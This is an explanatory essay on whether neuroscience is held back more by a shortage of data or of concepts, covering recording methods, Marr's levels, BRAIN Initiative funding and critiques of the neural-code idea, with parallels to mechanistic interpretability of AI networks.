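# Data and theory in neuroscience, and what the record suggests for AI interpretability

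## What neuroscience measures and what a theory would add

A central aim of neuroscience is to explain how networks of nerve cells turn what an animal senses into what it perceives, remembers and does. Over the past twenty years, much better tools have let researchers map the wiring of entire small brains, record thousands of cells at once and simulate pieces of brain tissue on supercomputers. Projects under one American programme have produced nearly 12 petabytes of data, spread across separate systems, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025). Yet neuroscientists have no agreed general theory of how neural circuits compute, and they disagree about what is preventing one.

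A similar question has come up in mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short), where researchers try to explain the behaviour of AI networks by the computations inside them. They use many of neuroscience's methods, but on systems they can inspect completely.

### Neurons, spikes and tuning

A nerve cell, or neuron, has a cell body, branching extensions (the dendrites) that take in signals, and usually one long extension (the axon) that carries signals away. A single neuron's dendrites receive input from thousands of other neurons, according to the psychology textbook Noba. Input changes the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, which is an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input generally produces more spikes rather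 than larger ones. Some neurons do not spike and instead signal by raising and lowering their voltage, according to Eyewire's *Neurons 101*.

The axon meets the next cell at a synapse. A spike arriving there triggers the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make the receiving neuron more likely to fire (at an excitatory synapse) or less likely (at an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength and change strength with experience, which is a large part of how animals learn.

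Much of what neuroscientists know about individual neurons concerns their tuning, or how a neuron's activity varies with a stimulus, a movement or some other variable. To measure it, an experimenter might show an animal bars at different angles and count the spikes at each angle. Many neurons in the visual cortex fire most for one angle and less as the bar turns away from it. A visual neuron also has a receptive field, the part of the visual scene in which a stimulus can change its firing. Many cells in the retina have a centre-surround receptive field, in which light on a small central spot raises the cell's firing and light on the ring around it lowers it, or the reverse. These cells respond weakly to even illumination and strongly to local contrast.

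Neurons can be tuned to variables much more abstract than light. A place cell in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. A grid cell, in a neighbouring area, fires at many places that form a hexagonal pattern. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, use such cases to defend the study of single neurons. If researchers reduce the joint activity of many place cells to a few dimensions and plot it, then do the same for many grid cells, the two plots look much alike, although individual place and grid cells behave differently and probably serve different purposes.

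Other information shows up only in groups of cells. The joint activity of many neurons, or population activity, can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The firing rates of 1,000 neurons fix one point, which traces a path as the rates change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions. The experimenters excluded every neuron that was individually selective for the details of an animal's task, and could still read out those details from the remaining population.

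### How researchers record and disturb nervous systems

An electrode near a neuron picks up its spikes with sub-millisecond precision. For most of the twentieth century, experimenters recorded one neuron or a handful at a time. Modern silicon probes carry hundreds of recording sites on a shank thinner than a hair. On a 2024 podcast from the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, the host Paul Middlebrooks introduced the neuroscientist Ken Harris as one of the first to record thousands of neurons simultaneously with high-density electrodes. Middlebrooks added that researchers were still grappling with what to do with them all. Electrodes sample only nearby cells and do not show how those cells connect.

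Calcium imaging relies on the calcium that flows into a neuron when it spikes. Researchers give neurons a fluorescent protein that brightens when it binds calcium, then film the tissue through a microscope. They can see where each cell lies and follow thousands of cells at once, or almost the whole brain in some small transparent animals. But the glow fades much more slowly than a spike, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

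*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) emphasizes that every instrument also limits the kind of explanation its data can support. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan psychologists use on human volunteers, can show how large networks of circuits relate to one another but cannot distinguish what the circuits within them represent. Silicon probes work at the scale of cells. The patch clamp, a glass pipette sealed onto a neuron's membrane, measures the currents inside a single cell.

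A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. They once did the tracing by hand, but software now does most of it and people correct its mistakes. The tissue is dead, so the map doesn't show neural activity, and it gives at best indirect evidence of how strongly each synapse acts.

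These methods all observe the brain, but to find out what a part of it contributes, experimenters interfere with it. They can destroy tissue (a lesion), silence it temporarily with a drug, or stimulate it with current. They can also use optogenetics, which puts light-sensitive proteins into chosen neurons so that light can switch those neurons on or off. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind during a short delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the motor-planning area on one side of the brain, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which recordings alone would not have established.

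Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues report that suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden loss disrupts circuits that normally receive the region's signals, but these can adjust in time. A researcher who had done only the silencing experiment might have concluded that the bird cannot sing without the region.

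The remaining kind of data is behaviour, which the other kinds are supposed to explain. Experimenters record choices, reaction times and movements, often from video. John Krakauer and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), point out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour and that one circuit can produce several different behaviours.

### Marr's levels

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the British neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system requires answering three separate questions: what problem it solves and why, what algorithm it uses, including how it represents information, and what physical parts carry out the algorithm. Neuroscientists call these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels, and Marr's standard example of a system with all three was a cash register.

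At the computational level, the cash register adds prices. Marr also asked why addition is the right operation. It is right because it meets shoppers' expectations of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up, or on whether the shopper pays for them together or in separate groups. Buying an item and then returning it should leave nothing to pay. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lists these conditions under mathematical names (the rule of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses).

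The algorithmic level concerns how the machine adds. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the sum 89 + 12 as an example. A machine that works in decimal digits adds 9 and 2, writes 1, carries 1, and gets 101. A machine that works in binary adds 1011001 and 0001100 and gets 1100101, which is the same number. The implementation level concerns what the machine is made of. It could be gears or transistors, and both can carry out either procedure.

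Many different algorithms can therefore carry out the same function, and many different physical systems can run the same algorithm. Marr concluded that researchers cannot understand neural processing unless they also know what the system achieves and how. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this position as a direct counter to the purely bottom-up work on vision of the time. The levels are connected, though. Some philosophers of science treat them as simplified descriptions of a single mechanism and object to studying them separately. Whittington and Dorrell argue that a few physical facts, such as that firing rates cannot fall below zero and that spikes use energy, narrow down which algorithms a brain is likely to use.

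### Describing, predicting, controlling and explaining

Scientists may want several things from a model of the brain, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Levenstein and colleagues use place cells to separate three kinds of explanation. A descriptive explanation characterizes the phenomenon, for instance with an equation that relates a cell's firing to the animal's position. A mechanistic explanation shows how the firing arises from the cell's inputs, connections and internal processes. A normative explanation gives the reason for having such cells, in this case the animal's need to know where it is. The mechanistic and normative explanations both take their terms from descriptive work, although such work is sometimes dismissed as mere description.

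Accurate prediction does not require a causal explanation. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising the level of dopamine, a neurotransmitter. The drug also causes headaches in some patients, so a statistical program might use headaches to predict quite accurately which patients will improve. But relieving the headache with a painkiller does not change the improvement, because the headache did not cause it. According to the article, a causal explanation identifies the predictive relationships that still hold after such interventions, and finding them requires experiments on the system's parts.

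Controlling a system is also different from explaining it. People can set a room's temperature with a thermostat without knowing how it works, and astronomers can explain an eclipse but can't change it. Doctors often learn that a treatment works before anyone can explain why, if anyone ever does.

Levenstein and colleagues use "theory" loosely, for any set of ideas that helps to explain something, and by that standard neuroscience has hundreds of theories. They reserve "model" for a definite structure, often a set of equations, that puts parts of a theory into a testable form. The complaint that neuroscience lacks theory makes sense only if "theory" has a stricter meaning, a compact set of principles from which researchers can derive many separate observations and predict new ones. Newton's laws are a familiar example. Researchers can derive the orbits of the planets, the tides and the return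 of comets from a few equations, so they don't need to remember each observation.

This definition depends heavily on compactness, which Lillicrap and Kording (2019) illustrate with games in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a mature brain resembles Go, since so much of its content comes from a complicated world. If so, a compact theory might explain how brains develop and learn, but there would be no short account of the mature brain. This is a conjecture, but it suggests that the lack of a theory of neural circuits could be due partly to the circuits themselves as well as to the people studying them.

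### Artificial networks and what interpretability researchers look for

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from simple units, which researchers also call neurons. The resemblance to real ones is slight. A typical artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results together with a constant b. It then passes the total through a simple function f:

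a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b)

A common choice for f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output a is the neuron's activation. It corresponds roughly to a firing rate, and the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ to synaptic strengths. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as input to later ones. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add components called attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another.

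The weights start out random, and a program adjusts them during training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Lillicrap and Kording note that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Engineers understand the code and have access to every weight, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

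Interpretability researchers try to fill this gap, and their two most important terms are "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a property of the input or of the network's state that the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that changing the activity corresponding to a feature should change the network's behaviour in the matching way. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, such as a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons. In these cases, researchers look for features as directions in the space of activations, often with tools such as sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a set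 of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. In one language model, researchers found a group of attention heads that work out the indirect object of a sentence, such as who received the drink when John gave one to Mary.

Interpretability closely resembles neuroscience, partly by design. Its researchers measure the tuning of artificial neurons, study their population activity, and silence them to see what changes. This silencing, called ablation, corresponds to a lesion in neuroscience. Hu and colleagues find that the two fields have moved through similar stages. Neuroscientists began with cells selective for bars or faces, went on to populations, and then asked how activity unfolds over time and which parts of it the rest of the brain uses. Researchers on image networks also began with selective units, and later discovered that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its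 importance for the task. Marr's questions also apply to interpretability. In 2024, He and colleagues judged that most interpretability work addressed the implementation level and some of it the algorithmic level, while the computational level was relatively neglected.

The main difference between neuroscience and AI interpretability is access to the system being studied, as Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, explains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Anyone who has a network's files can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and go back to the same neurons for more. The files contain the complete wiring diagram and the exact strength of every connection. Researchers can delete a neuron, set its activation to any value or rewrite a single weight, and then undo the change. Other laboratories can work on an identical copy,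 whereas no two animals have the same brain. Olah also notes that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones, because the network reuses the same weights at every position in the image. Today's language models are far larger than InceptionV1, but anyone with their files has the same complete access.

If neuroscience's difficulty is mainly access, then interpretability should largely escape it. Neuroscientists dispute whether access is the difficulty, and three views recur. Some think the field lacks data, and that large and varied datasets, together with algorithms to analyse them, will lead to fundamental insights into how the brain processes information. Jonas and Kording (2016) describe this belief as popular and test it in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* Others think the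 field lacks concepts, and that more recordings and interventions will not explain behaviour until researchers have worked out what a given behaviour consists of and at what level of organization to look for its causes. Still others would put prediction first. One article in The Transmitter's *The big picture* proposes training large models on vast amounts of neural data and accepting the brain's complexity.

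## The case that neuroscience is short of data

Neuroscientists often complain that their field is "data rich and theory poor". The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski described it that way in the early 1990s, according to *Radical embodied cognitive neuroscience*. In *Blending computational and experimental neuroscience* (2016), they still thought the field poor in theory, with many separate insights but no integrated explanation of how people see, recall the past or swat a fly. But they had come to think that it was also short of data about networks of neurons, and that this shortage was holding theory back.

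### Why theories of networks need network data

Churchland and Sejnowski argue that networks link individual neurons to the large-scale systems of the brain, so a theory that connects these levels has to explain how networks operate. Without data on networks, many such theories fit the known facts equally well.

Recording neurons one at a time doesn't show how their activity is related. Suppose two neurons each fire on half of an experiment's trials. They might always fire together, never fire together, or fire independently. An experimenter who records them on separate days gets the same result in all three cases. The problem grows quickly with the number of neurons. If each of ten neurons is either on or off at a given moment, the group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Specifying how often each state occurs takes 1,023 numbers, but recording each neuron separately gives only ten.

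Churchland and Sejnowski compare recording single neurons to looking at a scene through a soda straw and seeing one pixel at a time, from random places. They add that the field's concepts of brain function came from such recordings. An experimenter can measure tuning, for example, with a single electrode. The neurobiologist Rafael Yuste went further in *The brain activity map* (2013), arguing that a circuit's function emerges only from the coordinated activity of many neurons and proposing an international project to image all the activity in complete circuits.

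The classic experiments also restricted what the animal did. A monkey that repeats the same few movements hundreds of times produces data that are fairly easy to interpret, but uses only part of what its circuits can do. A neuron that seems tuned to movement direction might respond to many other things the experimenter never varied.

Results from different experiments are also hard to combine. One laboratory records a circuit's activity and another maps its wiring, but researchers have rarely done both for the same neurons. Researchers study decision-making with electrodes in monkeys, brain scans in people and lesions in rats, and those who use each method have their own vocabulary and assumptions. It is often unclear whether a finding in worms applies to mammals. Neuroscience can therefore have petabytes of data and still have very little about any one circuit. Ideally, researchers would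 record many neurons in one animal during long and varied behaviour, identify their types, and then map the connections between those same neurons.

### How small the samples are

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every seven years since the 1950s, according to *Mutual generation in neuronal activity across the brain via deep neural approach*. At that rate, recording capacity would grow from one neuron to about 1,000 in seventy years. *Synthetic Data Resource and Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms* gives the same figure for modern silicon probes, and up to about 10,000 for fast imaging. The largest imaging studies have recorded many more than that.

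A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology*. A recording of 10,000 neurons would cover one in ten million of them, and a recording of a million would cover one in 100,000. If recordings kept growing at the historical rate, going from 10,000 neurons to all 100 billion would take about 23 more doublings, or some 160 years.

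Few people think a theory has to wait for that, and a single local circuit is a fairer comparison. But sampling is a problem there too, because theories of circuits concern relations between cells. A probe that records a random 1% of the neurons in a circuit records both members of only about one pair in 10,000. If 1,000 neurons in the circuit send signals to a particular cell, the probe records about ten of them.

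These fractions do not show how much data is enough. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of a large country from about 1,000 people because they want averages and choose people at random. If many neurons carry much the same information, a small sample could also be enough. The case for more data is strongest if the important information lies in specific relations among cells, which small samples mostly miss.

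Neurons also have too many possible patterns of activity for researchers to rely on data alone. A thousand on-or-off neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 302 digits, and no recording could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Researchers who record more neurons also have more to explain, so they must assume that some patterns matter more than others, which is already a small piece of theory.

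### Jack Gallant and the 2018 debate

In March 2018, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society held a debate in Boston called "Big Data Versus Big Theory". One of the four speakers was Jack Gallant of the University of California, Berkeley, who uses brain imaging to study how people process what they see and hear. According to the society's *Watch the Debate* (2018), he called the debate silly and said the better question was whether theory or data was limiting progress more at the time.

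Gallant thought the field needed both theory and data, but he didn't believe that theory alone would be enough. In *Big Theory, Big Data, and Big Worries in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the blogger Neurocritic (2018) reports that Gallant called for better measurement tools, better experimental designs and an end to faulty analysis. In the meantime, he wanted researchers to use existing technology to collect large, rich sets of naturalistic data.

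Naturalistic data come from situations closer to ordinary life than most laboratory tasks. Volunteers might watch films or listen to stories in a scanner instead of looking at isolated shapes. Because thousands of properties of the sights and sounds vary, researchers can use one dataset to compare many hypotheses, including some that nobody had thought of when the experiment was run. But these properties tend to vary together. Faces in films usually come with voices, for instance, so researchers need careful statistics to work out which of the two a brain area responds to. Bad analysis can therefore do more harm here than in a simple experiment, where the experimenter varies one thing at a time.

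Another speaker, the computer scientist Alona Fyshe, also leaned towards data. She argued that theories should be flexible enough to adapt to data, and that people with enough data don't need to confine themselves to a strict theory.

Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in invertebrates, raised the most serious difficulty for this position. She agreed that researchers need good data on connections and that recording many neurons at once is a good idea. But she pointed out that even in a network of five neurons, different mechanisms can produce the same change in behaviour. A complete recording of all five might still fit several explanations. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by measuring the properties of every cell and synapse in each animal, but they might end up with a different account for each animal instead of a general theory. Marder also warned that models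 of large networks either leave out much of the biology or become too complicated to understand.

The psychologist Gary Marcus agreed with Jonas and Kording that current analysis methods are inadequate for understanding the brain. Gallant joked that their microprocessor paper should have been called "Neuroscience is Hard".

### The BRAIN Initiative

The United States government adopted much of the case for more data as policy in 2013, when it launched the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a working group of scientists for a plan, published in 2014 as *BRAIN 2025*. The neurobiologist Cornelia Bargmann, who presented the plan, said that researchers had studied neurons one at a time for 60 years and had imaged whole brains for 20. She said that most cognition occurs "somewhere in between", according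 to Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed*.

The plan had seven goals: to identify the brain's cell types, map its circuits, record their activity, intervene in them to establish causes, develop theory and methods of data analysis, study the human brain, and combine these approaches. The first five years were mainly for developing technology and the next five for using it to make discoveries. One of the largest projects, a census of brain cell types in mice, monkeys and humans, began in 2017 with a planned budget of $250 million over five years, according to *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*.

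Theory was therefore part of the plan from the start. In *The BRAIN Initiative*, the working group said it wanted tools in order to gain insight into how the nervous system functions. A later plan for the initiative's second phase still said that more attention could go to integrating the work of quantitative scientists with that of experimenters. *Computational neuroscience* quotes the plan's argument that theory can also guide the design of experiments. This modest criticism suggests that theory had not kept up with the tools.

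The working group recommended that annual spending rise to $400 million over the first six years and to $500 million over the next six, according to the Alliance for Eye and Vision Research's *BRAIN 2025*. Actual funding has been much less steady. Part of it comes from the regular NIH budget and part from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set aside different amounts for different years.

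| Fiscal year | Cures Act ($ million) | Regular NIH budget ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |

The budget fell in 2025 even though the Senate had asked for enough money to return the programme to its 2023 level, according to The Transmitter's *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year*. It then rose by a third in 2026, almost entirely because the Cures Act had scheduled a larger payment. But a bigger budget may not fund more projects, because NIH has begun to pay for some grants several years in advance, which uses up money sooner. This contributed to a 37% drop in the number of neuroscience grants it awarded in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026).

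The Cures Act money ended with fiscal year 2026. Unless Congress increases the regular budget, the BRAIN Initiative will have about $234 million in 2027, roughly a third of its 2023 peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reported that 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million to make up for the loss. In early December 2026, Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget. It had frozen federal spending at the previous year's levels until December 11, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026).

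The initiative has also tried to make results easier to combine. In August 2026, it announced a circuits programme that offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators and requires them to coordinate closely and share their work. Applicants had 38 days to form a team and write a proposal, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

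### Whether instruments come before concepts

Supporters of building tools first can point to history. *The Development and Analysis of Integrated Neuroscience Data* says that researchers with single electrodes could ask only how individual neurons respond to stimuli and relate to behaviour. Once they had electrode arrays and large-scale imaging, many began to ask how neurons interact. An older example is the silver stain that the Italian physician Camillo Golgi developed in 1873. It colours only a few cells in a piece of tissue, but colours them completely, so their full shapes are visible. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to argue that the nervous system consists of separate cells, which became a founding idea of neuroscience.

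Golgi looked at tissue prepared with the same stain and concluded that nerve cells form one continuous network. He still defended that view in 1906, when he and Cajal shared a Nobel Prize. The stain made the discovery possible, but the two men still had to interpret what they saw.

In *Introduction to Issue of Principia on Neurophilosophy* (2026), Patricia Churchland writes that many results from the newer tools were unpredicted and made researchers re-evaluate long-standing hypotheses. For example, signals related to decisions about movement turned up all across the cortex, not just in the areas researchers had associated with such decisions. Yet she finds few new explanations based on the data, and says neuroscientists still understand very little about how the data help explain how nervous systems work. Ten years after calling the old complaint half right, she repeats it without that qualification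 and argues that conceptual innovation is essential.

Her assessment counts against the hope that better tools would quickly lead to theory. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording had predicted that advances in molecular biology would eventually shift the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. But her assessment does not refute the case for more data. Recordings of thousands of neurons have been possible for only about 15 years, and they still cover a small part of a mammal's brain.

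Critics also object that scientists often build or adopt an instrument to test an idea they already have. Physicists built the LIGO detectors to look for gravitational waves, which Einstein had predicted a century before the detectors found them. In neuroscience, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the voltage clamp, which holds a membrane's voltage steady, to test ideas about the nerve impulse. Plans for mapping brain activity raised similar doubts. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits* predicts that the new tools will produce a huge amount of data and then asks, "what is the question?" *In Silico* argues that a useful survey of brain activity would ideally draw on several competing theories. Without them, researchers would have little basis for choosing which behaviour to study or what to measure.

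Genetics is another case in which the concept came first, and Marcus cited it in the 2018 debate. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel inferred that parents pass discrete factors to their offspring. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, and as late as 1926 he was unsure whether genes were real or just useful for calculation. In 1952, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase carried out the experiment that convinced many biologists that genes are made of DNA. Mendel did have a lot of data, from breeding and counting thousands of pea plants, but he needed no new instrument to collect it.

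## The case that neuroscience is short of concepts

Mendel's example appeals to neuroscientists who think their field is mainly short of ideas. In their view, researchers could record every neuron in a brain and still not know how to interpret the results. They disagree about which ideas are missing and at what stage of research their absence does the most harm.

### Knowing what to look for

Suppose a theorist has the complete connectome of a network of 1,000 neurons, including the strength of every synapse, in a table of up to a million numbers. The theorist could search it for clusters, loops, hubs or many other patterns, some of which would turn up by chance even in a table of random numbers. Someone who suspects that the network holds memories by sustaining its own activity would know to look for groups of neurons that strongly excite one another, and would learn something from not finding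 any. Without a few competing ideas like this, more detailed data only add more patterns to choose from.

The usual form of a neuroscience paper can hide this problem. Researchers often find an interesting pattern, propose one explanation, and show that it fits better than an alternative nobody believed. This comparison is weak evidence for the explanation.

In *Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience* (2017), the French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac worries about governments funding data collection on an industrial scale before scientists know what they are looking for. In a talk on the same theme for LabEx CORTEX, a research programme in Lyon, he asked whether large datasets and new AI algorithms are the soundest way to understand the brain, and whether scientists agree on enough to plan a "Mega-Science of the Mind". According to Ben-Ari's *Technology is a useful servant but a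 dangerous master* (2017), Frégnac is concerned that such projects take money from other approaches without any guarantee of a breakthrough. In *“Big Data” and Industrialisation of Neurosciences* (2018), Frégnac recommends that researchers identify the field's bottlenecks before they industrialize any part of it.

This is partly an argument about funding. It could be right even if neuroscientists had plenty of concepts, because a field with many promising theories could still fail to fund tests of them.

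### The comparison with the human genome

Supporters of brain mapping often compared it to the Human Genome Project, which sequenced nearly all of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The cognitive neuroscientist Tim Verstynen rejected the comparison in a post quoted in The Dish's *Neuroscience's Big Data Problem* (2013). He argued that biologists could use the sequence as soon as they had it because they already understood how DNA specifies proteins, whereas neuroscientists were still developing that kind of basic understanding of the brain.

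Biologists had an unusually simple theory. DNA has four letters, and cells read them in groups of three, which gives 4³ = 64 possible groups. Each group stands for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or marks the end of a protein. Biologists had completed a table of all 64 groups by the late 1960s, and anyone who knows where a protein's instructions begin and end can use it to work out the protein's amino acid sequence. Neuroscientists have no such table for working out a perception or a decision from a connectome or a recording of spikes.

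Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense When We Don't Even Know the "Neural Code"?* reviews several candidates for that code. In the 1920s, the British physiologist Edgar Adrian found that touch-sensitive neurons fire faster when pressed harder, which suggests a code based on firing rate. But the timing of spikes might matter too. If 1 stands for a spike and 0 for a gap, the sequences 010101 and 100011 have the same rate but could carry different information. Groups of neurons might also signal something by firing in synchrony. The article describes the evidence for any particular code as tentative and suggests that the brain might use all of them or none.

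But the comparison exaggerates how much theory the genome project had. The table applies only to the 1% to 2% of human DNA that encodes proteins. Biologists had nothing similar for the rest, or for how genetic differences contribute to common diseases, but the sequence was still useful to them as a reference. Brain mapping might also be useful before anyone has a theory of the brain. The neurobiologist Joshua Sanes drew a different parallel in Harvard Magazine's *Brain Mapping project to rival or surpass human genome project* (2013). He said that the BRAIN Initiative, like the genome project, would speed up work towards goals that scientists already shared, in this case building tools. Researchers can use better tools, such as electrodes, even if their theories differ.

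### Misleading words

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), the theorist Romain Brette argues that the search for a neural code wrongly assumes that the brain has one. He points out that what a neuron supposedly encodes depends on details of the experiment. Suppose a neuron fires more as a bar turns towards vertical, and also as the bar's contrast increases. Twenty spikes could then come from a low-contrast vertical bar or a high-contrast tilted one. The experimenter knows which it was, having set the contrast, but the spikes alone don't give the cells that receive them enough information to distinguish the two.

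Brette also argues that a code is useful only to someone who already knows what its symbols refer to. A telegraph operator can look up Morse code in a table, but an animal has no table that links spikes to objects. It has to learn how its sensations relate to its own actions, such as how the view shifts when it turns its head, and a spike count has no internal structure that could represent such relations. Finally, he objects that experimenters count spikes over a period they have chosen, while in the brain each spike affects other neurons at a particular moment, and their activity feeds back to the first neuron. This loop does not fit the idea of a message passing from the world to a reader.

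The article drew 27 published commentaries. One possible defence of "encodes" is that it often means only "varies with", which is harmless. The word becomes a problem when researchers infer from the correlation that the rest of the brain uses the spike count as a message. They can test that inference by changing the neuron's activity and observing what the animal does, so Brette's first objection could lead to better experiments even if nobody replaces the concept of a code.

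Other critics have similar complaints about other terms. *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* (2023) distinguishes concepts that came from neuroscience's own experiments, such as the synapse and the action potential, from those that neuroscientists borrowed from other fields and use as analogies. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, objects to everyday psychological words. People say they remember because they have memory, and have memory because they remember, so "memory" is both the thing to be explained and its explanation. Researchers who look for where memory is in the brain also assume that the brain has divisions that match their vocabulary.

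### Analysing behaviour first

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, John Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should usually work out what an animal is doing, and by what steps, before they try to explain how its circuits do it. Many researchers instead show that silencing a circuit stops a behaviour, then conclude that the circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" that behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues call these filler verbs because they restate the result without explaining how the circuit produces the behaviour.

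One example is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Many researchers inferred that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention. But the experiments did not include a separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything.

Their best example of the alternative is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for neurons to measure the difference. Signals from the two ears travel along a row of neurons from opposite ends, and each neuron fires most when both signals reach it at the same moment. If the sound arrives at the left ear at time t_L and takes d_L to travel from there to a particular neuron, and t_R and d_R are the corresponding times on the right, that neuron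 fires most when

t_L + d_L = t_R + d_R

A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so that ear's signal travels further along the row of neurons before it meets the signal from the right ear. The position of the most active neuron therefore indicates the direction of the sound. Decades later, experimenters found delay lines and coincidence-detecting neurons in the owl's brain, largely as Jeffress had predicted. Without his idea, they might have recorded the same cells and not known what the delays were for.

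Mammals such as gerbils solve the same problem differently. They appear to compare the overall activity of two large groups of neurons, one on each side of the brain. Researchers could not have learned this from behaviour alone, since Jeffress's method would also have let a gerbil find a sound. By analysing behaviour, they identified the problem the brain had to solve and formed a good hypothesis about how it did so, but they needed neural data to find out which animals the hypothesis was true of.

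Krakauer and colleagues also compare behaviour to the flocking of birds. In simulations, birds that follow simple rules, such as steering in the average direction of their neighbours, form realistic flocks. Nobody could discover such a rule by dissecting a bird. Scientific American's *Is Neuroscience Limited by Tools or Ideas?* agrees that neuroscientists neglect behaviour but objects to any suggestion that neurons cannot explain behaviour even in principle. The simulation supports this objection, since it derives the flock from what individual birds do. Both points can be true, because researchers may need to watch whole flocks to find the rules and may then be able to use them to explain the flock.

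### Where the path from data to understanding breaks down

In *Neural data science*, Paninski and Cunningham describe the path from experiment to insight as a series of steps. Researchers first record neural activity, then process the signals, for example by working out which neuron produced each spike that an electrode picked up. Next they look for structure in the results, such as a relationship between activity and a stimulus, or a few shared factors that account for the activity of many neurons. Scientific insight comes last and generally requires a model of what the structure does.

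Critics of data collection disagree about which step fails. A theorist who does not know what to look for in a connectome cannot get past the search for structure. Verstynen is mostly concerned with the next step, interpretation, because he expects the maps to make no more sense once researchers have them. Brette thinks researchers interpret data too readily, by treating a correlation as a message. Krakauer and colleagues see a problem before the recording, because an experimenter who chooses a poor task may record activity that has little to do with the animal's normal behaviour.

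### Why theory seldom guides experiments

The neurobiologist Gordon Shepherd writes in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* that neuroscientists have traditionally avoided theory because it seemed soft and vague next to experimental facts. Physics and chemistry, by contrast, advanced through close exchanges between theorists and experimenters.

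The Transmitter's *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists* describes this separation in practice. Theorists build models that few experimenters understand and fewer use. Experimenters sometimes add a theorist to a grant proposal, then largely forget the theory once the experiments start. The author, a theorist, calls the result "random walk science". Each scientist chooses the next experiment based on the last few, so the field moves in random directions and does not get far. A random walk of 100 steps typically ends only about as far from the start as 10 steps in a straight line.

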